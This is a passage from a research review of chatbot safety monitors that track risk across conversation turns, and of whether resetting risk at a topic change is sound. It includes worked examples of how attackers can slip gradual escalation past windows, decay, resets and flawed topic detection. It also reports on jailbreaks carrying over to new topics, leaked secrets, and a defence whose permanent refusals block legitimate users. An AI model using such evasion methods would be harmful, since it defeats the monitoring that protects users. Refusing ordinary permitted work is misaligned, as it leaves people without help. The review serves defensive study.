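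A sliding window discards old turns completely. Mishra and colleagues warn that a short window would miss the connection between mentions of the same person at turn 5 and turn 45. As with decay, risk that builds slowly enough never sets off an alarm. With a three-turn window and a threshold of 4, for example, turns that add 1.3 each never total more than 3.9. An attacker can also place harmless turns between the risky ones. If single neutral turns separate three turns that each add 1.5, the three-turn window never rises above 3, whereas a cumulative sum reaches 4.5.

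The test by Albrethsen and colleagues, in which guard models did as well or better with only the last five turns, probably overstates how well windows work. Its attacks had a median length of seven turns, so the window typically left out only the first two, although the longest attack had 49 turns. Llama Guard 4 improved the most, with its F1 score (a combined measure of how many attacks a system catches and how many of its alarms are correct) rising from 0.42 to 0.51. The researchers point out that an attacker can defeat a window by spreading the attack over more turns than it holds.

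Some systems also reset by time or session. The developer website DZone advises programmers building such monitors to store a separate anchor for each session and to end the session after a period of inactivity. Otherwise, when a user opens a new browser tab, the monitor may compare the new conversation with an old first message. This is a sensible fix for a software fault, but it gives a new baseline to anyone who waits long enough, even if the topic has not changed.

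### Replacing the anchor

Mishra and colleagues' main design keeps the anchor fixed for the whole session. They mention "re-anchoring" only as something a customer service system might do after a warning, alongside gentle nudges. That presumably means steering the user back to the original purpose, not updating the monitor.

They also sketch a moving anchor for company chatbots that look up documents before answering. The anchor would be the average embedding of the passages retrieved over the last few turns, and drift would be the distance from that average. They propose this as an idea to test and give no results.

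Drift measured from a moving anchor rises sharply when the subject changes abruptly, but hardly at all when it changes gradually. Suppose each turn of a gradual escalation rotates the conversation's embedding by 15 degrees, always in the same direction. Measured from a fixed anchor, drift is 0.03 after one turn, 0.50 after four and 1.00 after six, so it passes Mishra and colleagues' warning level of 0.85 at the sixth turn. An anchor that averages the previous three turns soon settles 30 degrees behind the conversation, so drift stays at 0.13 however far the conversation goes.

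Suppose a user jumps to an unrelated subject, a rotation of 90 degrees, and stays there. With the moving anchor, drift is 1.00 at the jump, then 0.55, 0.11 and 0. The monitor therefore warns about the harmless jump but not about the escalation. A fixed anchor warns about both, but after the jump, drift stays at 1.00 for the rest of the conversation.

Replacing the anchor only at a declared topic change works better in this example. The jump sets a new anchor, which makes drift 0. The escalation is still measured from where it began, as long as the topic-shift detector doesn't treat any single 15-degree step as a new topic. If the detector declares a new topic halfway through the escalation, drift restarts from 0 and reaches only 0.29 by the sixth turn.

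Replacing the anchor doesn't affect the rest of a combined score. In Mishra and colleagues' monitor, the disclosure record and the refusal trend would continue unchanged, and an operator would have to decide separately whether to reset them. The refusal trend is the slope of a line fitted to the last few replies, so after a reset it can't be calculated until two new replies have arrived.

### Forgetting that a network learns from examples

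A monitor can also learn from training data how much of the past to keep. DeepContext, the system of Albrethsen and colleagues, uses a gated recurrent unit, a type of neural network that updates a memory each time it receives new input. The memory is a list of 2,048 numbers, $h_t$, in each of three layers. At every turn, the network computes a candidate for the new memory, $\tilde{h}_t$, and blends it with the old one:

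$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number. The update gate, $z_t$, is a list of values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current turn and the old memory. A gate value of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old number, and a value of 0.9 keeps only 10%. The gate has the same role as $\lambda_t$ in the earlier formula, except that each number in the memory has its own fraction, which can change at every turn.

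The network also has a component called a reset gate, $r_t$, but this does not erase the memory by itself. It controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W e_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current turn, and $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned during training. A full reset would require every value of the reset gate to be 0 and every value of the update gate to be 1. The new memory would then depend on the current turn alone.

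The network could learn to drop a gardening question and keep a suspicious request for personal details, but what it learns depends on the training data. Albrethsen and colleagues trained it on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, to separate malicious conversations from harmless ones, not to recognize topic changes. It may learn to ignore topic changes if they are common in the harmless conversations, or to treat them as suspicious if they are more common in the attacks.

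In the test that compared it with nine other systems, DeepContext caught 83% of attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Those two percentages imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of roughly 3.5%. DeepContext raised the alarm at turn 4.24 on average, and its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the next-best systems. These results describe the whole system. Albrethsen and colleagues don't measure what the gates do at topic changes or compare DeepContext with a version that keeps a fixed fraction of its memory, so the results are evidence for learned memory in general but not for learned resets.

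A learned rule is also harder to inspect than a fixed one. Under half carry-over, an operator knows that a score of 3 becomes 1.5 at a topic change. A learned rule uses thousands of separate fractions that depend on the wording of each turn, so the operator would have to run experiments to find out how the score changes.

### A refusal that never expires

At the other extreme, the defence in *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refuses every later message, without evaluating it, once it has refused one. The researchers argue that later messages are probably part of the same attack, however harmless they look, and that evaluating them would only give the attacker more chances. They accept that this also blocks users who were wrongly refused, because they designed the system for settings where security comes first.

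Even before a refusal, the scoring rule works against anyone who turns to a harmless-looking subject. It starts from a rating of the current turn, $R_i$, between 1 and 5, and adds a penalty, $\Omega$, if the previous turn's checks found malicious intent in the conversation or a reply that might assist harm:

$$F^{(i)} = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\Omega.$$

The penalty applies in full when the current turn has the lowest rating, by half when the rating is 3, and not at all when it is 5, so earlier turns affect the score most when the current turn looks harmless. A further penalty applies when scores trend upward, but as written the condition also covers three equal scores in a row, so a steadily harmless conversation would trigger it too.

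The defence stopped nearly all attacks in tests. X-Teaming, an automated attack in which several AI agents plan and refine a conversation, succeeded 98–100% of the time against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B model, depending on the set of harmful requests. With the defence, it succeeded 1.3–4.0% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 87–92% to 0.2–1.6%. Both models are small and fairly old. Ma and colleagues did not measure how much of the improvement came from making refusals permanent.

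On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. Most of these refusals came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

The main harm of a permanent refusal is the loss of the rest of the conversation, which a test made of single prompts can't measure. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 18% of harmless conversations are locked by turn 20. A gardener who triggers a refusal by asking about pesticides would then get no answer about taxes either. A topic change is an obvious time for such a system to evaluate the user again, but it's also when Ma and colleagues expect an attacker to try again.

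### How a reset can cause a false alarm

A reset never raises the score when the score is a cumulative sum, but it can under some other rules. In Corll's formula, designed for software that checks messages on their way to a chatbot, earlier harmless turns lower the score, and a reset would remove that reduction.

Each kind of suspicious phrase adds to its turn's score: 0.3 for a claim that an administrator has approved the request, for example, and 0.5 for an instruction to switch to an unrestricted mode. The formula then combines the turn scores:

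$$\text{score} = \text{peak} + 0.45 \times \frac{\text{turns with a match}}{\text{all turns}} + 0.15 \times (\text{categories} - 1) + \text{bonuses}.$$

The peak is the highest turn score so far, and the third term counts how many different kinds of suspicious phrase have appeared. The system adds 0.2 when scores rise over three or more turns in a row, and 0.7 when a user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

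Suppose four turns score 0, 0, 0 and 0.3. The peak is 0.3 and one turn in four has a match, so the total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41, and the request passes. If a topic-shift detector flags a new topic just before the last turn and the monitor does a full reset, only that turn is left. The share of matching turns rises from a quarter to 1 and the total becomes 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the system blocks a request it would have allowed without the reset.

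By default, the system evaluates a conversation only once it has at least two user messages. The false alarm above occurs if that minimum applies to the whole conversation. If it applies to the current segment, the system waits for a second message on the new topic, but a false alarm can still occur. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3 give a total of 0.48 without a reset and 0.75 with a reset after the third turn.

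Counting the minimum by segment can also hide an attack. Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0, with two different kinds of suspicious phrase. Without a reset, the total reaches 0.85 at the third turn and the system blocks the request. With a reset after the second turn, neither segment scores above 0.63.

Corll's tests suggest that this credit for harmless turns is important for avoiding false alarms. The system caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Sixty of the harmless conversations contained a single suspicious turn among several ordinary ones, and the system correctly allowed all of them. If a detector had declared a new topic just before each suspicious turn, the system would have blocked all 60 under a full reset with the minimum counted over the whole conversation.

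The 90.8% figure is probably too optimistic for real attacks, because Corll built nearly all of the attack conversations from sentences chosen to fit the categories the system searches for. The harmless conversations are better evidence, since 10,000 of them came from WildChat. Some of them must have changed topic, and the system kept its false-positive rate low without a reset. According to Corll, the false alarms came from phrases in role-play, creative writing and discussions of AI, so a reset would not address their cause.

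Lowering the weight on the share of matching turns from 0.45 to 0.375 would prevent the false alarm in the first example. A lone turn that scores 0.3 would then total 0.675 after a reset and pass. But at that weight the system caught only 77.4% of attacks in Corll's validation tests, because persistent attacks that use only phrases scoring 0.3 also total 0.675.

Partial carry-over also avoids the false alarm, but an operator must first decide how to apply it to this formula. One option is to halve the counts of earlier turns and earlier matches. In the first example, the three harmless turns then count as one and a half, so the share of matching turns is 1 out of 2.5 and the total is 0.48. The operator would still have to decide whether to halve the peak, and whether a suspicious phrase from the old topic should count as a separate category in the new one.

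## Does changing the topic end the danger built up earlier?

Changing the topic ends only part of the danger, because the earlier turns stay in the model's input and can affect what it writes about the new topic. Resetting the risk score makes sense only if the risk was confined to the old topic.

Changing the topic clearly ends only the risk tied to the topic itself. For example, questions about poisonous pesticides look more dangerous than questions about taxes, whoever asks them. Risk can also come from the user, since a person who has tried to get one dangerous answer may try for another on a different subject. A third source is the model's state, meaning the text it has read so far, which may include a jailbreak, a harmful answer or a secret.

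### After a model has given one harmful answer

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, ran the most direct test of whether compliance carries over to new subjects. In the first turn of their benchmark, MTJ-Bench, they use an automated jailbreak to try to get the model to answer one of 320 harmful requests. In the second turn, the user asks an unrelated harmful question with no jailbreak. The researchers tested four attack methods on 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, with ten unrelated questions after each first request, or 3,200 for each attack method.

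On average, the models answered between 20% and 29% of the unrelated questions, depending on the attack method. These averages include conversations in which the first jailbreak failed. The effect of a successful jailbreak can be worked out from other figures in the paper. If $a$ is the share of first attacks that succeed, $s$ the overall success rate in the second turn, and $f$ the second-turn success rate after a failed first attack, then the second-turn success rate after a successful first attack is

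$$\frac{s - (1-a)f}{a}.$$

For Llama 3 8B and GCG, an attack that adds machine-optimized text to the request, this gives (0.1047 − 0.8375 × 0.0713) / 0.1625, or about 28%, compared with 7% after a failed attack. Averaged over all 15 models, the GCG figures are about 37% and 9%, and every model was more likely to answer the unrelated question after a successful first jailbreak. The calculation assumes that the paper reports $f$ as a share of the conversations in which the first attack failed. If $f$ is a share of all conversations, the averages become about 28% and 22%, and six of the 15 models were less likely to answer after a successful jailbreak.

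Changing the subject seemed to help somewhat. After a successful GCG attack, the models gave harmful answers to 55% of follow-up questions on the same subject and 37% of unrelated ones. This comparison is loose because many of the related questions just asked for more detail, and a different model judged the answers.

The benchmark has no control in which the user asks the second question in a fresh conversation. It also doesn't show whether the model's own harmful answer or the jailbreak text caused the later compliance, because both remain in the conversation after the user changes the subject. For the same reason, which one caused it hardly matters for a reset rule.

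The paper's age is the more serious limitation. Yang and colleagues first drafted it in June 2024, and most of the models they tested were already weak at refusing harmful requests. Claude 3 Sonnet, the only proprietary model, answered about 11% of the unrelated questions with three of the attack methods and 3% with the fourth. Apparently nobody has repeated the test on current models.

### Evidence from newer models

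The closest recent evidence concerns refusals and comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which tested nine production models in August 2026. In one condition, the model first received an extreme request that it usually refused, then a milder request on another topic. The milder requests asked for an opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism.

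Claude Opus 5 complied with the milder question 16.8 percentage points more often after the unrelated refusal than when asked directly, and Opus 4.5 complied 10.7 points more often. Five other models complied 11.8 to 30.5 points less often. An earlier exchange can therefore affect answers on a new topic in current models too, but whether it raises or lowers compliance depends on the model.

These were not dangerous requests, and the two questions had the same form even when their topics differed. Jordan also points out that the design has no harmless first turn on an unrelated topic, so it can't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of changing the subject. The result is still a reason to be cautious about MTJ-Bench. If a refusal makes some models less willing to answer the next question, the 9% success rate after a failed jailbreak may be lower than the rate in a fresh conversation,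 which would exaggerate the gap.

Other recent studies keep to one task or harmful goal, so they show that earlier turns can affect safety but not that the effect carries over to a new topic. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations with a simulated hostile user for up to 101 steps. The share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by step 11. The user's messages later became milder, but the model's replies did not become correspondingly safer. The paper cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

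Conversation history can also make a model more careful. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), breaking a cybersecurity task into a series of steps reduced compliance from 74.2% to 57.2% across eight models. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe actions continued despite a safety reminder in 1.0% to 85.7% of cases, depending on the model. An operator would therefore have to measure how much danger carries over in its own model.

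### Secrets stay available

Information that a user gives early in a conversation also remains available after the subject changes. Maldonado Romero (2026) tested this in *PrivDrift* with 1,000 short dialogues, 900 of them synthetic. Each opened with a user mentioning a phone number, an email address, a US Social Security number or a credit card number. After zero to six turns on unrelated topics, the researcher asked the model for it in three ways: directly, with a plausible reason, and urgently.

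At least one of the three requests got the model to reveal the secret in 38.7% of dialogues with DeepSeek-R1, 47.7% with GPT-OSS-120B and 54.6% with Qwen3-VL-235B. Leakage dipped after about three unrelated turns and then rose again. No model's leakage came close to falling to a tenth of its initial rate, the paper's standard for lasting suppression.

The type of secret affected how often the models revealed it far more than the number of unrelated turns did. The models revealed email addresses in 57–81% of responses and phone numbers in 46–71%, but Social Security and credit card numbers in at most 6%. They seem to have reacted to the format of the number instead of treating everything the user had disclosed as confidential.

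"Leakage" is a slightly harsh word for some of these cases, since someone who asks a chatbot to repeat a phone number they gave it ten minutes ago probably wants the number. The danger arises when another person takes over the session or the chatbot reads a document containing hostile instructions. The test is also weak evidence about very long conversations, because even the dialogues with six unrelated turns averaged only 568 words. But it shows that a few turns on another subject don't reliably protect against leakage, so a monitor that records sensitive disclosures should keep that record when the topic changes.

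### Changes in the model's manner

A long conversation can also change how a model presents itself. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real coding sessions given by volunteers. They copied a session at several points and added a message telling the model to set the coding task aside and answer a brief, unrelated question. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

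In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. For example, a model that would normally have denied having preferences chose Python when asked for its favorite programming language. In a later test of newer models, the difference was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Many coding tools save space by replacing older turns with a summary, a process called compaction. Compaction did not restore the usual manner either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points. Reminding the model that it was an AI assistant, in about 78 tokens (word fragments), brought nearly all the models' scores close to the maximum.

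These results are weak evidence about danger. Naming a favorite language is harmless, and the main comparison used five questions about coding, so the subject changed little. With the full set of 25 questions, the shifts were smaller for 22 of the 23 models. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for one model was 0.165 points, and its direction depended on which of five judge models scored the sessions.

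The shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated coding sessions produced a similar effect. So the old subject can influence answers after the user has left it, but a score that only grows as the conversation gets longer would describe this influence badly.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, studied a more worrying change, in which chatbots increasingly endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. Their pilot, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers just 27 conversations of 12 turns each. Nine invented users each talked to the chatbot under three policies: no intervention, a single safety instruction, and repeated interventions to ground the conversation.

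Repeated grounding lowered the average endorsement score, on a scale from −1 to 4, by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Liu and colleagues detected no difference between repeated grounding and the single instruction. The pilot had only nine users and relied on automated judges, so its results justify little more than a larger study. The abstract mentions no change of topic, so the pilot doesn't show whether changing the topic would have helped.

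### The part that does end with the topic

Some of the score comes from harmless messages, such as the role-play and fiction that Corll's system mistook for attacks. When a user writes a scene in which a character takes on a new identity, the text may match the same pattern as an attempt to remove a chatbot's restrictions. If the user then asks a tax question, the earlier match is no reason to treat that question as suspicious. Resetting the score when the topic changes would not undo the original false alarm, but it would stop the leftover score from causing another.

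Drift from the anchor is even more closely tied to the topic. The distance between roses and taxes depends on the two subjects, and it doesn't become more alarming the longer the user talks about taxes. If the change of subject is genuine, a monitor can replace its anchor and its normal risk level without losing evidence about the user or the model, as long as it keeps its other records.

Part of the model's state may also fade when the topic changes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activity of three open models to measure how close each stayed to its default assistant character. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved it away from that character, while coding and other practical tasks kept it close. The latest user message predicted how close the model was better than the model's earlier position did. Switching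 from an intense personal conversation to a tax return might therefore be enough to bring the model back to its default character. But the paper measured character, and a model that has returned to its usual character can still read a jailbreak or secret from earlier in the conversation.

### How much of the assumption survives

The assumption that changing the topic ends the earlier danger holds for the anchor and the normal risk level, but only partly for the accumulated risk score. That score combines reactions to a sensitive subject with evidence about the user and the model, and carrying over a fixed fraction of it reduces both by the same proportion.

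Suppose two conversations each have a score of 3 when the topic changes. In one, a gardener has asked about pesticides, and in the other, the model has just answered a harmful request. Halving the score leaves both at 1.5, which is too high for the gardener and probably too low for the jailbroken model.

A monitor could handle topic changes better if it recorded why the risk score rose. Judging a user's intentions is hard, and nobody seems to have measured how often users who attempt an attack on one topic try again on another in the same conversation. The model's state is easier to check, because the monitor can search the conversation for a harmful answer, a secret or known jailbreak text. If it finds any of these, it should keep counting that risk for as long as the text, or a summary that preserves its substance, remains in the model's input.

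The assumption that changing the topic ends the earlier danger is correct in nearly all conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, almost all scores come from harmless users, and discarding them at a topic change usually does no harm. The assumption is much less reliable in the rare conversations the monitor is meant to catch, where an earlier jailbreak may still be affecting the model after the subject has changed.

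## How well can software detect a change of topic?

Software detects an abrupt jump to an unrelated subject fairly well, but it often fails when a conversation moves to a related one. People also disagree about the related cases, so it's hard to say what the right answer is. A monitor that resets at topic changes may raise a false alarm if it misses a change. If it detects a change that hasn't happened, it discards evidence about a topic the user is still discussing.

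### What counts as a new topic

In *TIAGE*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021) give a definition of topic change that later researchers have reused. They had 25 people label 7,861 utterances (single messages by one speaker) in 500 small-talk conversations between strangers. Their guidelines list five things an utterance can do, and only the last two count as a change of topic.

| What the message does | Example from the guidelines | New topic? |
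|---|---|---|
| Comments on what the other person said | Praising photography after the other person mentions it | No |
| Answers a question | Replying "I teach Spanish" when asked about teaching cooking | No |
| Develops a sub-topic | Moving from pets in general to the care of huskies | No |
| Introduces a relevant but different topic | Moving from a love of drawing to a love of eating | Yes |
| Changes the topic completely | Moving from hobbies to favourite animals | Yes |

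Under this scheme, the gardener develops a sub-topic by asking how often to spray the roses, and changes the topic completely by asking about taxes. A question about how poisonous the spray is to people is harder to classify, because it could be a sub-topic of spraying or a relevant but different topic.

Other researchers define a change of topic differently. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *SuperDialseg*, used 9,478 conversations in which people ask about a document, and counted a new topic when the conversation moved to another section of the document. *On Memory Construction and Retrieval* (2025), a paper on how chatbots store long conversations, has a rubric that groups turns connected by one purpose. In *When F1 Fails* (2025), Coen argues that no single level of detail is correct, because topics often change gradually and contain smaller topics. Whoever runs a monitor would therefore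 have to choose how large a change should trigger a reset.

### How far people agree

Two people labelled each utterance in TIAGE, and their agreement was only moderate. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of utterances on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Xie and colleagues report 0.479. Conversations in their data average about 15.6 utterances, of which 3.5 change the topic, so the two people would agree by chance on about 65% of utterances. A kappa of 0.479 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 82%.

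Most of that agreement concerns utterances that plainly continue the topic. When the researchers treated one person's labels as correct and scored the other person against them, the second person found 61% of the topic changes (the recall, $r$), and 69% of the changes that person marked were correct (the precision, $p$). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r} = 0.644.$$

Software that scores above 0.644 on this dataset matches the labels better than a second person did. Any further improvement might reflect better detection, or only a closer fit to these annotators' habits.

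For SuperDialseg, the kappa of 0.536 measures how well people agree with the labels that Jiang and colleagues derived automatically from the documents, not how well people agree with each other.

### Comparing neighbouring messages

The oldest automatic approach looks for places where the wording or meaning changes sharply. TextTiling, a method from 1997, computes the similarity between the text just before and just after each gap in a conversation. It then measures how far the similarity at that gap, $s$, falls below the nearest peaks on the left, $L$, and on the right, $R$:

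$$\text{depth} = (L - s) + (R - s).$$

Suppose neighbouring messages about roses have a similarity of 0.7, the jump to taxes lowers it to 0.2, and the next messages about taxes raise it to 0.6. The depth is the fall plus the rise, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the method declares a new topic if the depth exceeds a threshold. But a monitor that has to decide at the jump can calculate only the fall, because the next messages haven't been written yet.

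A simpler method needs no later messages. Xie and colleagues declared a new topic whenever the cosine similarity between a message and the preceding conversation fell below 0.25. The method found only 20% of the topic changes, and 34% of the declared changes were real, for an F1 score of 0.250.

One likely reason is that many of the messages that changed the topic began with a polite comment on the old one, such as "that's cool", which presumably makes the whole message more similar to what came before. Ordinary answers can also be quite dissimilar to the question. The same problem appeared earlier with drift, which was high even for turns that belonged to the conversation.

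### Training on labelled conversations

A supervised classifier learns from conversations in which people have marked the topic changes. In 2021, Xie and colleagues trained T5, a small language model by current standards, on 300 such conversations. Given each message and the ones before it, the model reached an F1 of 0.682, slightly above the second human annotator's score.

Such classifiers transfer badly between definitions of a topic. In 2023 tests by Jiang and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 0.784 on the SuperDialseg dataset after training on it, but 0.373 on the TIAGE dataset. After training on TIAGE, it scored 0.572 there and 0.276 on SuperDialseg. A company using a trained detector would probably need its own users' conversations labeled at the level of detail at which it wants to reset.

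These results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers are still developing trained detectors. *CobSeg* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a small detector that gives extra weight to words near the beginning and end of each message. Separate parts of the model detect signs that the old topic is ending and a new one is beginning. The detector runs without calling a large language model, which makes it cheaper and lets a company keep conversations on its own computers.

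The detector's accuracy depends heavily on how abrupt the changes are. It scored 0.984 on DialSeg711, which consists of unrelated conversations joined end to end, but only 0.544 on TIAGE, where people changed the subject themselves. When it was trained on a tenth of the data, its score fell to 0.955 on DialSeg711 and 0.387 on TIAGE. Natural changes are therefore harder to detect and take more labelled examples to learn.

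F1 counts a boundary that is one message out of place as a complete miss. Another measure, $P_k$, penalizes near misses less. It slides a window along the conversation and counts how often the detector's output differs from the labels on whether the window contains a boundary. Lower is better, and random guessing gives about 50%. Sun and colleagues' detector had a $P_k$ of 1.0% on DialSeg711 and 29.3% on TIAGE, so near misses alone don't explain the gap between the two datasets.

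Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The T5 classifier that scored 0.682 in its original paper scored 0.576 on the same dataset in tests by Jiang and colleagues, and 0.066 in tests by Sun and colleagues. Differences in training and scoring can evidently affect scores more than differences between methods.

### Labelling the intent first

A large language model can detect topic changes without any training on labelled conversations, but the way the question is put to it makes a big difference. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Def-DTS*, gave GPT-4o a whole conversation and had it take three steps for each utterance:

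1. Summarize up to two earlier utterances and up to three later ones.
2. Decide which of five intents the utterance has, using a list based on the five cases in TIAGE.
3. Declare a new topic if the intent is to introduce a relevant but different topic or to change the topic completely, and otherwise declare none.

This method reached an F1 of 0.699 on TIAGE. Without the summaries and intents, the model scored 0.605. With the summaries but not the intents, it scored only 0.524, so the gain came mainly from the intents, which make the model choose between well-defined cases. The method's agreement with the human labels was a kappa of 0.485, about the same as the agreement between the two human annotators.

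In the researchers' tests on 100 conversations, the method found 210 of 315 topic changes and flagged 76 others that the annotators hadn't marked. If each detected change had triggered a reset, a third of the real changes would have passed without one, and 27% of the resets would have come in the middle of a topic.

| Detector | Year | What it reads | F1 on natural changes (TIAGE) | F1 on joined conversations (DialSeg711) |
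|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold (Xie and colleagues) | 2021 | Current and earlier messages | 0.250 | Not tested |
| Trained T5 (Xie and colleagues) | 2021 | Current and earlier messages | 0.682 | Not tested |
| Second human annotator (Xie and colleagues) | 2021 | Up to two later messages as well | 0.644 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o with intent labels (Lee and colleagues) | 2025 | Whole conversation | 0.699 | 0.979 |
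| Small trained detector (Sun and colleagues) | 2026 | Whole conversation | 0.544 | 0.984 |

In *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026) found that language models can outperform older methods on general text but aren't yet reliable enough to depend on. Current models may well do better than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but a better model can't remove the disagreement between the people who write the labels.

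### Deciding while the conversation is still going

A monitor has to choose its baseline before the chatbot replies, but many of the best detectors use later messages, which help show whether the conversation stays on the new subject or returns to the old one. When Lee and colleagues left later messages out of the summaries, F1 fell from 0.699 to 0.659. The model's prompt still contained the whole conversation, so a detector without any later messages would probably do worse.

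Xie and colleagues encouraged their annotators to look two utterances ahead to recognize slow changes of topic. A live detector has to reproduce the annotators' labels without access to those later utterances.

One solution is to wait before recording a switch. *Walking through Discussions* (2026) describes a system that follows classroom discussions and records a switch only when another topic has been consistently more relevant across several recent stretches of talk. This keeps it from reacting to a passing remark. A safety monitor that waited in this way would still judge the first few turns about taxes against the baseline from the conversation about roses, so it could raise a false alarm before the reset.

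If the monitor waits two turns to confirm a new topic and then sets the whole score to zero, it also discards the risk from the new topic's first two turns. To avoid this, it would have to store each turn's contribution to the score separately and remove only the contributions from before the change.

The best recent test of live detection is *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Netflix. They joined parts of separate conversations and asked ten language models whether each user message began a new topic. The models saw only that message and the earlier ones. One set of conversations consisted of factual questions and the other of small talk.

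| Model | F1 on factual questions | F1 on small talk |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 0.548 |

The strongest model detected abrupt changes between factual subjects almost perfectly without reading ahead. Small talk was harder for most models, probably because the vocabulary changes less between subjects. An explicit phrase such as "switching gears" raised o3's score on small talk to 0.861 and Llama's to 0.774. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

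The kind of error a model makes matters for a reset. Sinha and colleagues also report an F1 for messages that continue the topic, which allows a rough estimate of each kind. If each test conversation contains one topic change and the scores pool all the messages, most of GPT-4o's errors must have been false topic changes. On those assumptions, it mislabeled roughly 10% of the continuing messages in the factual set as new topics, and nearly 20% in the small talk set.

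Wrongly detecting a new topic on even 10% of turns would seriously weaken a monitor that uses full resets. In the earlier example of gradual escalation, five turns at 12% risk set off the alarm only if the monitor adds up all five. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reset at turns two to five is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The monitor would therefore fail to raise the alarm at the fifth turn in about a third of such attacks, even if the attacker did nothing to confuse the detector.

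Detection was worst in long conversations, which also give an attacker the most room to escalate. When Sinha and colleagues moved the topic change from the second user message towards the twentieth, most of the models became less accurate, although those that reason before answering declined more slowly. One remedy they suggest is to make the detector steadily more willing to declare a new topic as the conversation gets longer. That could help a chatbot ignore irrelevant old messages, but in a safety monitor it would make a false reset most likely after a long build-up.

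The threshold for declaring a new topic has a similar effect. Coen tested a detector whose threshold had been tuned separately on each dataset. It declared 0.64 boundaries for every real one on DialSeg711 and 3.97 on TIAGE. On TIAGE, placing the correct number of boundaries at even intervals, regardless of content, scored about as well as TextTiling (0.633 against 0.628) when a boundary one message away counted as correct. A detector can therefore get a respectable score by placing boundaries about as often as the annotators did, which is little use to a monitor that needs to know whether a particular turn begins a new topic.

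### Relevant but different

Errors are most common at the border between a sub-topic and a relevant but different topic. In the error breakdown by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o assigned one of these two intents to 423 of 1,464 utterances in TIAGE, and these account for 115 of its 181 errors. Its decisions were right for 73% of them, compared with 94% of the utterances it classified as comments or answers.

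Only 27 of the 284 utterances that GPT-4o classified as starting a new topic changed the topic completely. The other 257 introduced something relevant but different. So in natural small talk, unlike in datasets made by joining conversations, most topic changes are partial and therefore difficult to detect. The live test by Sinha and colleagues left out partial changes, so its high scores apply to the easiest cases.

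The result was even worse on SuperDialseg, where Lee and colleagues used a different list of intents. GPT-4o classified about 1,800 utterances as questions related to what came before and treated nearly all of them as continuing the topic, but according to the labels, 55% of them began a new topic. These may not have been errors in the ordinary sense, because a follow-up question can be closely related to the last answer and still concern another section of the document.

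Gradual escalation would fall mostly in this difficult class, since each request builds on the model's last reply. The monitor would then keep the earlier evidence only if the detector labeled the new request a sub-topic rather than a relevant but different topic. The datasets all consist of ordinary conversation, so the error rates don't measure how well the detector works when a speaker tries to mislead it.

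A detector could also label the kind of topic change it finds. *ES-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for chatbots, uses separate labels for new topics that are related to the previous discussion and those that are completely unrelated. A monitor with the same labels could reset only for unrelated topics. It would raise more false alarms than a monitor that reset at every change, since most natural changes are to related topics, but it would avoid resetting on those changes, where the detector is least reliable.

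The rubric in *On Memory Construction and Retrieval* suggests testing instead whether the turns serve one purpose. Someone who asks about a building's cameras, then its locks, then the guards' working hours has arguably raised three topics, but may have a single plan. Keeping those turns together would preserve the evidence that the monitor needs. But an innocent facilities manager could ask the same three questions, and the test requires knowing the purpose behind them, which is what the monitor was supposed to work out.

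## Can an attacker pass off escalation as a new subject?

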